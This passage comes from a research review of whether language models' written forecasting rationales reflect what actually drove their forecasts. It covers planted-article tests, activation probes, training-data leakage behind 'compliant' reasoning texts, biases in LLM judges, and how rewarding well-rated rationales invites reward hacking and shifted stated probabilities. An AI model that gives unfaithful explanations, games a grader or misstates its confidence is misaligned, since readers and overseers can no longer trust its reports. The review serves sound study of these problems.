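The model was therefore very easy to mislead, but its reasoning usually named the source. A reader can then look up the article and discard a forecast that depends on a bad one. However, the reader can't tell from the text how much the article mattered. A model that mentions four articles may have based nearly all its confidence on one of them.

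The two tests also set different standards, since the written reasoning only has to mention a planted article but has to change when an article is removed. A fabricated article that contradicts the others is also hard for the model to ignore, whereas a fourth report that agrees with three others may raise its confidence without giving it anything new to write about. Sarfati and colleagues caution that the rates of silent influence aren't directly comparable.

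### Looking inside the model

Instead of reading a model's written reasoning, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes words. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that make predictions from these numbers, to estimate whether the 8B model's answer would turn out to be right.

When removing or planting an article moved the stated probability, it usually also moved the estimate from the probe, which the researchers call a lie detector. The sizes of the two shifts had a correlation of 0.565 across 1,792 cases, and the shifts were in the same direction 83.6% of the time. In the 107 silent cases, the directions matched 78.5% of the time.

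That name is too strong. The probe and the stated probability both estimate the chance that the answer is right, so it isn't surprising that they move together more closely than the probability moves with a count of shared words. The 0.565 also covers the planted articles, while the 0.215 for the text comes only from removals. If the probe reads the same runs that produced the stated probabilities, random variation between runs would affect both, so their agreement can't rule out chance in the silent cases. The researchers already knew which article they had removed, but the probe shows only that the model's confidence changed, not which article changed it.

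The probes were more convincing as a check on confidence. When the 8B model stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right only 44% of the time. The probe's average calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. But the probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, both methods assigned the right answer higher confidence about 76% of the time. A simple correction that replaced 93% with 70% might therefore have achieved much of the same improvement without looking inside the model. The case that a model knows more than it states is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe gave the right answer higher confidence 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the stated confidence.

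Other tools for reading activations have been less successful at explaining behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave an AI agent a model's conversation and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Three such tools, all successful in earlier research, didn't improve the agent's predictions. Their outputs often described both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The agent's task was harder than the probe's, because the agent had to predict the effect of an edit, while the probe could read the model after the edit.

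### Answering before reasoning

If a model gives the same answer without its reasoning, the reasoning may not have produced the answer. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on a larger, 32-billion-parameter Eternis model. They gave it an empty reasoning section and made it answer immediately, then compared the results with runs where it reasoned freely.

When forced to answer without reasoning, the model gave its usual answer on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two sets from other sources. Its confidence barely changed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two conditions on the main set. Reasoning made the model about 1.9 percentage points more accurate on that set, and helped less on the others. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning only 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time. A rule that skipped the reasoning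 when the model already strongly favoured one answer reduced the generated text by 30% to 47%, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

These figures come from the 32B model, while the removal, planting and probe results come from the 8B model. Nobody has shown, then, that the same reasoning both left out influences on the answer and had little effect on it. One hint that the 8B model behaves similarly is that probes could estimate whether its answer was right almost as well before it began reasoning as afterwards.

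Forced answering tests whether a model needed to write its reasons down, not whether those reasons are true. A matching answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is a post-hoc justification. Someone who guesses that 12 × 12 is 144 and then works it out has still done a real calculation. Reasons written after a decision can also be accurate. A model may settle on a court at once because an article names it, and then correctly give that as its reason.

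How much a model needs its reasoning also depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B answer before they had finished reasoning. On general-knowledge questions, the models could give their final answers almost from the start but kept writing as if undecided. On graduate-level science questions, their early answers were near chance at first and improved as the reasoning went on. Many of the forecasting questions probably resemble the general-knowledge ones. The 8B Eternis model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the correct answer, compared with 26% to 33% otherwise. Much of its success therefore came from finding the answer in the prompt. A forecast that combines a past frequency with the time left before a deadline might depend more on written steps.

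In older models, asking for reasons could change the forecast. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues asked Google's PaLM 2 for probabilities with and without a rationale first, and the probabilities were consistently higher with one. A reader who asked that model to explain a forecast would therefore have received an explanation of a different forecast. People also tend to think an event more likely after explaining why it might occur, though the cause may be different. The forecasts without rationales had better Brier scores because most of the events didn't happen. This was largely luck, since PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities to everything. Its average probabilities for the events and for their opposites added up to about 86% instead of 100%.

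### Clean reasoning about a known outcome

Some influences on a model's forecast come from its training, so changing the prompt can't remove them. This matters when researchers test a model on past events, because its training data may include the outcomes. Researchers can tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date, but that doesn't remove what it has already learned.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 477 yes-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions resolved before any model's training data ended, and the rest after every model's training data ended. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets.

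The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets. When asked to reason step by step, three models trained specifically to reason still had Brier scores 0.097 better on questions whose outcomes they could have seen, and the other six had scores 0.067 better. Yet GPT-4o found no reference to later information in more than 98% of the reasoning texts on those questions. Human checkers agreed with 94% of its judgments, but they checked only 36 texts. GPT-4o flagged so few texts that removing them could hardly have affected the gap.

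Harder questions seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, because human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a far smaller difference. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions whose outcomes neither model could have seen in training.

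The models may also have benefited from background knowledge rather than a remembered outcome. A model trained on news from 2024 could use reports that a candidate was ill or behind in the polls without recalling who won. Its written reasoning would still leave out an influence on the forecast, but the model wouldn't necessarily have worked backwards from the answer. Each of the two models' forecasts became sharply worse at around the end of its own training data. This is easier to explain by remembered outcomes, though a sudden lack of background news might produce some of the same effect.

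Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning taught the three reasoning models to write compliant texts while reaching the remembered answer. These models may also remember more than the other six. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) cites evidence that larger models memorise more facts. A comparison of three models with six others can't separate these explanations.

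In one example, a Gemini model had to forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It wrote that 10–20% might be a rough starting point, then gave 4%. There were good reasons to go lower, but remembering the outcome would also have lowered the forecast, and readers can't tell from the text which it was.

A related method measures how much each written claim matters. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split rationales into single claims and ran the model again with different combinations of them. Suppose a model is forecasting a treaty as of March. It says 50% with no claims, 60% after reading that most countries have ratified, 70% after reading that the last country ratified in June, and 85% after reading both. A claim's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the claims could arrive:

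most countries have ratified: ½ × [(60 − 50) + (85 − 70)] = 12.5 points

the last country ratified in June: ½ × [(70 − 50) + (85 − 60)] = 22.5 points

The June claim uses information from after the cutoff date and accounts for 22.5 of the 35 points, so the leaked share of the effect is 64%. Three models told to respect a cutoff date had average leaked shares of 5.2%, 2.7% and 1.0% on questions that had resolved before their training data ended. On questions whose outcomes couldn't have been in their training data, the shares were 0.6% or less.

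This method detects only what the model writes down, so it would not flag most of the texts that GPT-4o rated clean. It also measures how claims affect a model that reads them, which may differ from what influenced the original forecast.

### Explanations that help an observer

Studies so far have mostly counted cases where a model's explanation didn't reflect how it reached its answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether explanations contain useful information about how a model decides. If they do, reading them should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions.

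Their 18 models made yes-no judgments about people and situations, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave soon. Each model explained its answer. An observer, which was another language model, then predicted how the first model would judge a similar case that differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. The observer predicted once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

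gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises the observer's accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations raised accuracy on average, with gains from 11% to 37%. The result held when observers read the model's private reasoning instead of the explanation written for a user.

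Some explanations were misleading. Between 5% and 15% of the time, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women. Its stated reason was a preference for not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women. Some errors are unavoidable because models don't always answer consistently, but inconsistency accounted for less than half of the shortfall in the two models the researchers checked.

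An explanation might also help because it is sensible, even if it reveals nothing about the model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
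| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than an outsider's in every family, which suggests that they contain some knowledge an outsider lacks. But an outsider's explanations gave about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of the gain seems to come from a plausible account of why anyone would give that answer, much as Nisbett and Wilson argued about people.

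*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that a model's explanations helped both people and language models predict its behaviour. With explanations, a weaker language-model observer became about 30 percentage points more accurate, and a stronger one about 15 points. Explanations written after the answer helped as much as step-by-step reasoning written before it, so a post-hoc explanation can still be informative about a model's behaviour.

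Karvonen and colleagues are more sceptical. They looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and tested its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 got the range of a computer function wrong in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed two of the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. Few people would have guessed that the names were causing an arithmetic error.

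They trained models to explain such behaviour. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific predictions were often wrong. The researchers also found no sign of private self-knowledge. When they trained two small models to predict both their own behaviour and each other's, neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

The studies probably disagree largely because their tasks differ. Mayne and colleagues used cases described by a few attributes, each a sensible reason for a judgment. People also explain their own choices fairly well under those conditions, but badly when the cause is something like the position of a stocking on a table. A forecast based on polls and past frequencies resembles the cases in Mayne's study, but one that depends on article order or question wording doesn't. The positive results also concern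 yes-no judgments, so they don't show whether an explanation would help anyone predict a change from 60% to 70%.

### Are the tests fair?

In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that common tests of faithfulness are poorly suited to language models. A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Even a missing comma can change its answer, so a change after an edit may have nothing to do with the edit's content. The model can also rely on what it learned in training, so removing a decisive fact from the prompt may leave its answer unchanged.

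All three objections apply to the removal test. The repeated runs only partly deal with randomness, and removing an article also shortens the prompt and renumbers the other articles. A better comparison would replace the article with an irrelevant one of the same length. However, the objections don't support either side. If a model is unstable, honest reasoning could look unfaithful, and if it already knows an article's contents, an important source could look irrelevant. The planted articles and the test with observers also change the prompt.

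Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest evaluating a model's explanation as an argument rather than treating it as a record of how the model decided, just as a reader can use Anna's nine tram lines regardless of how she arrived at 85%. But they also warn that it isn't safe to act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with their suggestion unless the reader can verify the argument independently.

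Even a perfect test of whether a model's reasoning is faithful wouldn't identify which forecasts are accurate. On question-answering tasks, *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between how unfaithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct, although unfaithfulness in the final answer step was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer.

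## Are the model rationales that judges prefer attached to better forecasts?

Human ratings of rationales barely predicted the accuracy of single tournament forecasts, but they were better at identifying accurate forecasters. Language-model judges now rate other models' rationales, and researchers can compare those ratings with accuracy too. Most of this evidence compares whole models, which is easier than judging single forecasts.

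### Two rankings of the same models

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which language models forecast events on the prediction market Kalshi before they resolve. About three quarters of the events are sports. Every model receives the same news sources and market prices, so differences between forecasts reflect how the models use information rather than how well they search for it.

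To grade the reasoning, the researchers prompted the models to explain their forecasts in detail. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored each rationale from 1 to 5 on five criteria: the choice of sources, the evidence drawn from them, how well it combined that evidence, whether the probability followed from the reasoning, and the treatment of uncertainty.

| Model | Average reasoning score | Brier score, 1,367 events | Brier score, 100 events |
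|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 0.184 | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 | 0.166 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 | 0.173 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 | 0.196 |

On the full set of events, GPT-5 is first and Llama 4 Scout is last on both measures, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is second for reasoning and fourth for accuracy. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the rank correlation is

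1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.7

where 1 would mean identical rankings. Five models can come in 120 different orders, and 14 of those would give a correlation of at least 0.7. Two unrelated rankings would therefore match this well about 12% of the time.

However, the researchers ran their reasoning experiments on a random subset of 100 events, so accuracy should be compared on that subset rather than the full set. On those events, Gemini 2.5 Flash is also second for accuracy, and the rank correlation rises to 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation at least that high. But rewording the prompt changed some models' Brier scores by up to 0.01, so the order of the middle ranks is uncertain.

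Yang and colleagues also give reasoning scores for eleven model versions, including these five. The rank correlation between those scores and accuracy on the full set of events is about 0.89. Much of that correlation comes from GPT-4o and two Llama 4 models, which rank lowest on both measures. Among the other eight versions, the correlation is about 0.73, and three of those eight are GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning.

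A more capable model is likely to be better at both writing and forecasting, which could explain most of this. If no track record existed, a reader could still use average reasoning scores to choose between two models. But comparing averages doesn't show whether GPT-5's better-rated rationales come with its better forecasts, which is what someone reading a single forecast needs to know.

Because the prompt includes market prices, a model can also forecast well without reasoning well. The market's probabilities scored 0.187 on the full set, better than every model in the table except GPT-5. A model could copy those probabilities, as Ben copied the crowd's number for the tram line, and write whatever rationale the judge would prefer.

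Yang and colleagues also tested whether the prompt for detailed reasoning changed the forecasts. The differences in Brier score were insignificant for all twelve models, ranging from 0.019 better for Grok 4 to 0.014 worse for Llama 4 Scout. The researchers suggest that the prompt mainly produces a structured summary. If so, the judge was grading an account of a forecast the model would have made anyway.

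### Checking reasons against what happened

*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's reasoning with a record of the events that turned out to matter, so it relies less on a judge's taste. Its 345 questions have already resolved, but the model works from a simulated date and can search only articles published before that date. The model submits a forecast, its sources and, in some settings, a graph of dated events with causal links between them.

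A second AI system then reads coverage up to the resolution date and builds its own graph to explain the outcome. Comparing the forecaster's work with the second system's gives two scores. Source precision is the share of the forecaster's sources that the second system also used. Key-event recall is the share of the five most influential events in the second system's graph that also appear in the forecaster's graph, with similar wording and dates no more than a week apart.

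The main test used six models and 120 questions. Chi and colleagues excluded questions that opened before a model's training data ended, which left 525 forecasts in each setting.

| What the model could do | Key-event recall, right forecasts | Key-event recall, wrong forecasts | Source precision, right forecasts | Source precision, wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a graph from memory | 5.1% | 4.7% | – | – |
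| Search | – | – | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and build a graph | 10.8% | 8.0% | 62.6% | 48.0% |

The only large gap between right and wrong forecasts is in source precision when the models both searched and built a graph. When they only searched, wrong forecasts relied on nearly as many relevant sources as right ones.

Chi and colleagues report average recall of key events, but not how many right forecasts had invalid reasoning or how many wrong ones had valid reasoning. We can still use the averages to calculate the minimum share of forecasts that missed every key event. A forecast that recovers at least one of five key events has a recall of at least 20%. The right forecasts averaged 10.8%, so at most 54% of them recovered any event and at least 46% missed all five. By the same calculation, at least 60% of the wrong forecasts missed all five.

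This low recall is less bad than it sounds because the measure is very strict. A forecast can miss all five key events and still have sound reasoning. The simulated date falls halfway through each question's forecasting period, so some of the events may not have happened yet. Even one day before resolution, the models recovered only 14.4% of them. A matching method that tolerated more rewording raised recall in the search-and-graph setting from 9.8% to 14.2%.

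Judging reasoning in hindsight also favours forecasts that came true. Suppose a forecaster gives a treaty a 70% chance of ratification because most parliaments have approved it, but one government then collapses and the treaty fails. The second system will pick out the events behind the collapse, so the forecaster's reasoning will score poorly even if 70% was a sensible estimate. This could account for part of the gap in scores between right and wrong forecasts. Questions with plenty of news coverage may also be easier to answer and to find relevant sources for.

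Human checkers accepted only 68% of 492 events from the second system's graphs and rejected 23% for factual errors, most often because the cited article didn't support the event. The source-precision gap varied widely between models, from 29 points for Gemini 3 Pro to −4 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, though each model had only 21 to 53 wrong forecasts.

Building a graph lowered the share of correct answers from 68.8% to 64.4% and gave all six models worse Brier scores than searching alone. Chi and colleagues think the models can find relevant events but are poor at turning them into a probability.

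*TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a result more favourable to judges. Models forecast series of numbers, such as electricity use, taxi trips and share prices, and Gemini 3 Pro scored their reasoning. Models with higher scores made smaller errors. But the judge compared each rationale with a reference, which an ordinary reader would not have. The researchers' system wrote these references with knowledge of future events, and the researchers kept a reference only if the forecast based on it beat a simple baseline. Forecasting correctness was also one of the four scoring criteria.

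When models predicted upcoming events as part of their reasoning, the judge gave their rationales for Amazon's and Apple's share prices between 4.97 and 5.00 out of 5 for relevance to the domain, but only 2.5 to 3.4 for forecasting correctness. A reader who didn't know the actual prices might have noticed only the relevance. Ahamed and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning reduced Gemini 3 Pro's error on solar power by about 20%, but in one case raised its error on Amazon's share price from 0.715 to 1.114. They call this narrative bias, meaning that models invent causal stories that make the forecast worse. Such stories are easy to invent for a share price that moves mostly at random.

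### What agreement with people proves

Yang and colleagues checked Prophet Arena's model judge by having people score 170 of the rationales on the same criteria, without seeing the judge's scores or which model wrote each rationale. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.42 points on average, and more than 94% were within one point.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two raters who tossed coins to choose between 3 and 4 would differ by 0.5 points on average and never by more than one. The real scores were more spread out, so the judge and the people probably agreed more than they would by chance, but we can't tell how much more from these figures.

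A standard correction for chance is

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each approve 80% of rationales at random, they agree 68% of the time. If they actually agree 84% of the time, their agreement corrected for chance is only 50%. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on 541,000 judgments and found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Some judges also moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks, so a judge that does well on chatbot answers may not do well on forecasts.

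Even strong agreement would prove little about accuracy. If a judge's scores have a correlation of a with human ratings, and human ratings have a correlation of b with accuracy, the judge's own correlation with accuracy can be anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between raters' scores for rationales and the accuracy of single tournament forecasts. A judge whose scores correlated at 0.9 with those raters' scores could have a correlation with accuracy anywhere from −0.37 to 0.50. If the judge had learned only the raters' preferences, its correlation with accuracy would be about 0.06.

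People and judges can also agree for superficial reasons. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built simple predictors that used only the surface form of two competing answers. These matched 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used collection of people's choices between chatbot answers, compared with about half for guessing.

### What sways a judge, and what doesn't

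Studies from 2023 found that language-model judges strongly favoured long answers. This bias seems to have weakened, since *Reliability without Validity* found almost none in any of its 21 judges. But Chen and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which a rule based only on length reproduced the "correct" verdicts better than the judge did.

Both results can be true, because the bias may be in the verdicts used to test the judge. In RewardBench, another collection of paired answers, the preferred answers were kept no longer than the rejected ones to control for length, so choosing the shorter answer was right 60% of the time. The tournament raters preferred longer rationales, so a judge tuned to match them would learn to favor length even if it had no such bias before.

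Smaller judges are still easy to sway. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare pairs of summaries. Padding one summary with redundant text moved verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points, and a more assertive tone had about the same effect. Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency increased the shifts to 9 to 14 points for padding and 8 to 14 for tone. The researchers give no confidence intervals, so the exact differences are uncertain. Prophet Arena's judge also worked through a list of criteria, but it was a much larger model and scored one rationale at a time.

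Judges also respond to labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that they favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled simply as human, and both over answers labelled as a language model's. They also preferred answers labelled as recent. The judges rarely mentioned the labels in their written reasons, so reading those reasons wouldn't reveal the bias. The labels described the answer itself rather than the sources it quoted, so the result doesn't show that a rationale can score higher by citing authorities.

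A judge can resist all of these influences and still judge poorly. Chen and colleagues point out that a thermometer stuck at one reading is perfectly consistent. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed, then edited the claims slightly. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit preserved the meaning, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit altered the meaning enough to require a different verdict. Human annotators, rather than another model, decided which edits should change the verdict.

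The judges were especially likely to miss edits that added certainty. For example, if a paper claimed that a method "may improve" flood forecasts in one river basin, the judges would be more likely to notice an edit that extended the claim to all basins than one that changed "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves". The difference was about 12 percentage points, and all seven judges showed it.

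This would be a serious weakness in a judge of forecasts, because extreme confidence was the strongest warning sign in the tournament data. If judges read forecasts as they read scientific claims, changing "the parties will probably sign" to "the parties will certainly sign" would often leave the score unchanged. The change might raise the score, since Tapwal and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language-model judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not. Prophet Arena's criteria offer some protection by giving marks for recognising uncertainty, but a model could earn those marks by listing several things that might go wrong while still giving a probability of 95%.

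## Why might rewarding good-looking reasons teach persuasion?

A judge that overlooks unwarranted certainty can mislead one reader at a time, but if its scores are used as a training reward, a model can learn to exploit that weakness on every question. Simple mathematics shows how this could happen, though the figures are illustrative and don't predict what any particular model would do.

### Picking the best-rated rationale

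Suppose a model makes sixteen forecasts on a question, each with its own rationale, and a grader keeps the one with the best-rated rationale. Reinforcement learning does something similar many times over. If ratings and accuracy have a correlation of r, a rationale rated one standard deviation above average comes with a forecast that is, on average, r standard deviations more accurate. So

expected gain in accuracy = r × m(n)

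where n is the number of rationales and m(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). For n = 16, m(n) is about 1.77. With the correlation of 0.07 from the 2011–2015 tournament, the gain is 0.12 standard deviations. With the 0.19 from the 2025 questions, it is 0.34. An average forecast would move from the 50th percentile to roughly the 55th or the 63rd.

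The formula also works for anything else that correlates with ratings. Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the tournament ratings and length, so the best-rated of sixteen rationales would be about 1.1 standard deviations longer than average. In standard deviations, picking the best-rated rationale increases length nine times as much as accuracy. Even the best-rated of a thousand rationales would come with a gain in accuracy of only 0.23 standard deviations at r = 0.07.

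The calculation assumes that ratings follow a bell curve, that the attempts are independent and that accuracy rises in a straight line with ratings. The last assumption is doubtful, because accuracy in the tournament hardly changed across the top two thirds of ratings. Picking the best of sixteen might therefore do little more than avoid the worst. The calculation also assumes that a correlation measured across many people holds for one model's attempts at one question. Some of the tournament correlation may exist because diligent people both write better rationales and forecast better, and such differences between people are absent when the same model writes all sixteen.

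As long as r is positive, though, selection in this simple model slightly improves the forecasts and greatly improves how the texts look. Selection can make forecasts worse, or produce reasons unrelated to them, only if the forecaster can adjust its text and its number separately.

### Rewarding the number and the text separately

Suppose training rewards a model for a low Brier score and adds a bonus for a well-rated text. As before, p is the probability the model believes and q is the one it states. Let T be the text's rating, from 0 to 1, and w the weight on that rating. Then

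expected reward = −p(1 − p) − (q − p)² + w × T

The stated probability affects only the second term, and the text affects only the third. The model therefore earns the most reward by honestly reporting its probability estimate and writing whatever text the grader rates highest. The text earns the same reward whether or not the reasons it gives produced the forecast.

Anna would face the same incentive. Suppose w is 0.1, and a grader would give 0.3 to a rationale that honestly mentions her cheerful friend and 0.9 to one that cites the nine comparable tram lines. Her total score is 0.06 higher if she cites the tram lines, regardless of what her forecast was based on or when the line opens.

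A model that reasons in writing before it answers may not be able to separate its reasoning from its forecast so neatly, because the text can change the number. The outcome reward then gives it some incentive to write useful reasoning. But the combined reward still favors a worse forecast if the text is rated highly enough. With w at 0.1, a rating 0.3 higher offsets a Brier score 0.03 worse. That difference in Brier score is slightly larger than the gap between the average forecasts of the tournament groups judged on accuracy and on process.

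### Rewarding a text that fits the number

One fix is to have the grader check whether the text supports the probability, as Prophet Arena's judge did. But the rating then depends on the probability, and some probabilities are easier to defend than others.

Let T(q) be the rating of the best text the model can write for a stated probability q. The expected reward is now

−p(1 − p) − (q − p)² + w × T(q)

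At the best q, a tiny change in q makes no difference to the expected reward, so the derivative is zero:

−2(q − p) + w × T′(q) = 0

which gives

q = p + (w/2) × T′(q)

Here T′(q) is the slope of the rating, or how fast it rises with the stated probability. A slope of 1 means that each extra percentage point adds 0.01 to the rating. With that slope and a weight of 0.1, the shift is 0.05, so the stated probability will be 75% when the model's actual estimate is 70%.

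The shift makes the expected Brier score only 0.0025 worse, while the better rating adds 0.005 to the reward. But the increase in the Brier score grows with the square of the weight.

| Weight on the rating (slope 1) | Stated probability when the model believes 70% | Expected worsening of the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 0.04 |

A slope of 1 is steep, since it would take the rating from 0 to 1 over the whole range. The direction also depends on what the grader likes. A grader who likes firm conclusions pushes forecasts towards 0% and 100%, while one who likes caution pulls them towards the middle. A grader who likes agreement with the crowd might improve them.

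The same problem arises whenever a forecaster cares about something besides the score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough, and a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. A proper scoring rule no longer guarantees an honest forecast, because exaggerating the chance of rain may win business for the hall. Boutilier proposes a payment that cancels out the forecaster's interest, but the mayor has to know how much that interest is worth. The designer of a training reward would have to know the slope of the grader's ratings to correct the reward in the same way.

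Even a desire to do well in a competition can lead forecasters to misreport their beliefs. In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely gets the best expected score by reporting about 84.3%.

### When the correlation itself breaks down

The selection calculation treated r as fixed, but r describes only the rationales it was measured on, and training changes the rationales. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal and correlates with it under ordinary behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy breaks that correlation and produces worse results on the real goal than before. For example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes among ordinary drivers, but stops doing so once a program controls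 some of the cars and maximises speed.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law.

The selection calculation is an example of *regressional* Goodhart because selecting for high ratings also selects for whatever else raises them, such as length. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows r can lower their expectations accordingly. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* suggests that Goodhart's law is about things going unexpectedly wrong, not about this kind of unavoidable error.

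*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces cases unlike any on which the measure was checked. The rated tournament rationales averaged 133 words, and people wrote them without much help. After long training, a model might write rationales that satisfy every criterion at once. Nobody can tell from the tournament data how accurate the accompanying forecasts would be.

In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing whatever made it informative. If long rationales were a good sign in the tournament only because diligent people wrote them, a model that learns to write more hasn't necessarily done more research. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also uses length as its example.

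In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with a different goal works out what the measure rewards and acts on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models of 2022 as too weak for this, but said later ones might be capable of it. A model can also become persuasive without any such plan, if training keeps reinforcing texts that happen to sway the grader.

The correlation between ratings and accuracy can fall without indicating harm. If both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.19, the correlation within the top-rated sixteenth of forecasts is only about 0.07, even though those forecasts are more accurate than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign because the goal keeps improving even after the measure stops distinguishing among the best cases.

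Selection is more dangerous when the measure occasionally overestimates the goal by an enormous amount. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that with enough of these errors, stricter selection can lead to worse results on the goal. By the paper's rule of thumb, even a measure that has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal may do harm if used to select fewer than the top 49% of candidates. A rating with a maximum of 5 can't contain errors that large, so the result is only a loose guide to rationales.

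*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found reward hacking in simulations even where the proxy and the goal had a substantial positive correlation. The correlation was lower for trained models than for early ones, but still high. A positive correlation before training, or even afterwards, therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking.

### How pressure on reasons could improve judgment

The strongest reply is that true conclusions are usually easier to defend, so rewarding convincing reasons tends to move forecasts towards the truth. Suppose a model's forecast is 60% when the evidence supports 75%. If the better arguments favour a higher number, the same shift of 0.05 raises the forecast to 65%. The expected penalty for the error in the probability then falls from 0.15² = 0.0225 to 0.10² = 0.01.

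In experiments by Jones and colleagues, true answers were sometimes easier to argue for than false ones, but not on questions where participants felt unsure, as people often do about forecasts.

A grader can also require work that improves the forecast. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes only the score, from improvement, which also changes the true outcome. A model that looks up how often comparable tram lines opened on time may still make a better forecast, even if it does so only because a rubric requires it.

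Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a scoring scheme can produce real effort. In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. An hour of study is worth 2 units on both the test and the homework. An hour of cheating is worth 3 units on the test alone, and an hour of copying is worth 3 on the homework alone. So dishonesty is the quickest way to raise either mark by itself. But matching one hour of study takes

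2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 hours

of cheating and copying. The teacher can therefore weight the two marks so that the student does best by spending all the time studying. If the sum were below 1, no scheme based on those marks could achieve this, as long as higher marks never lowered the grade.

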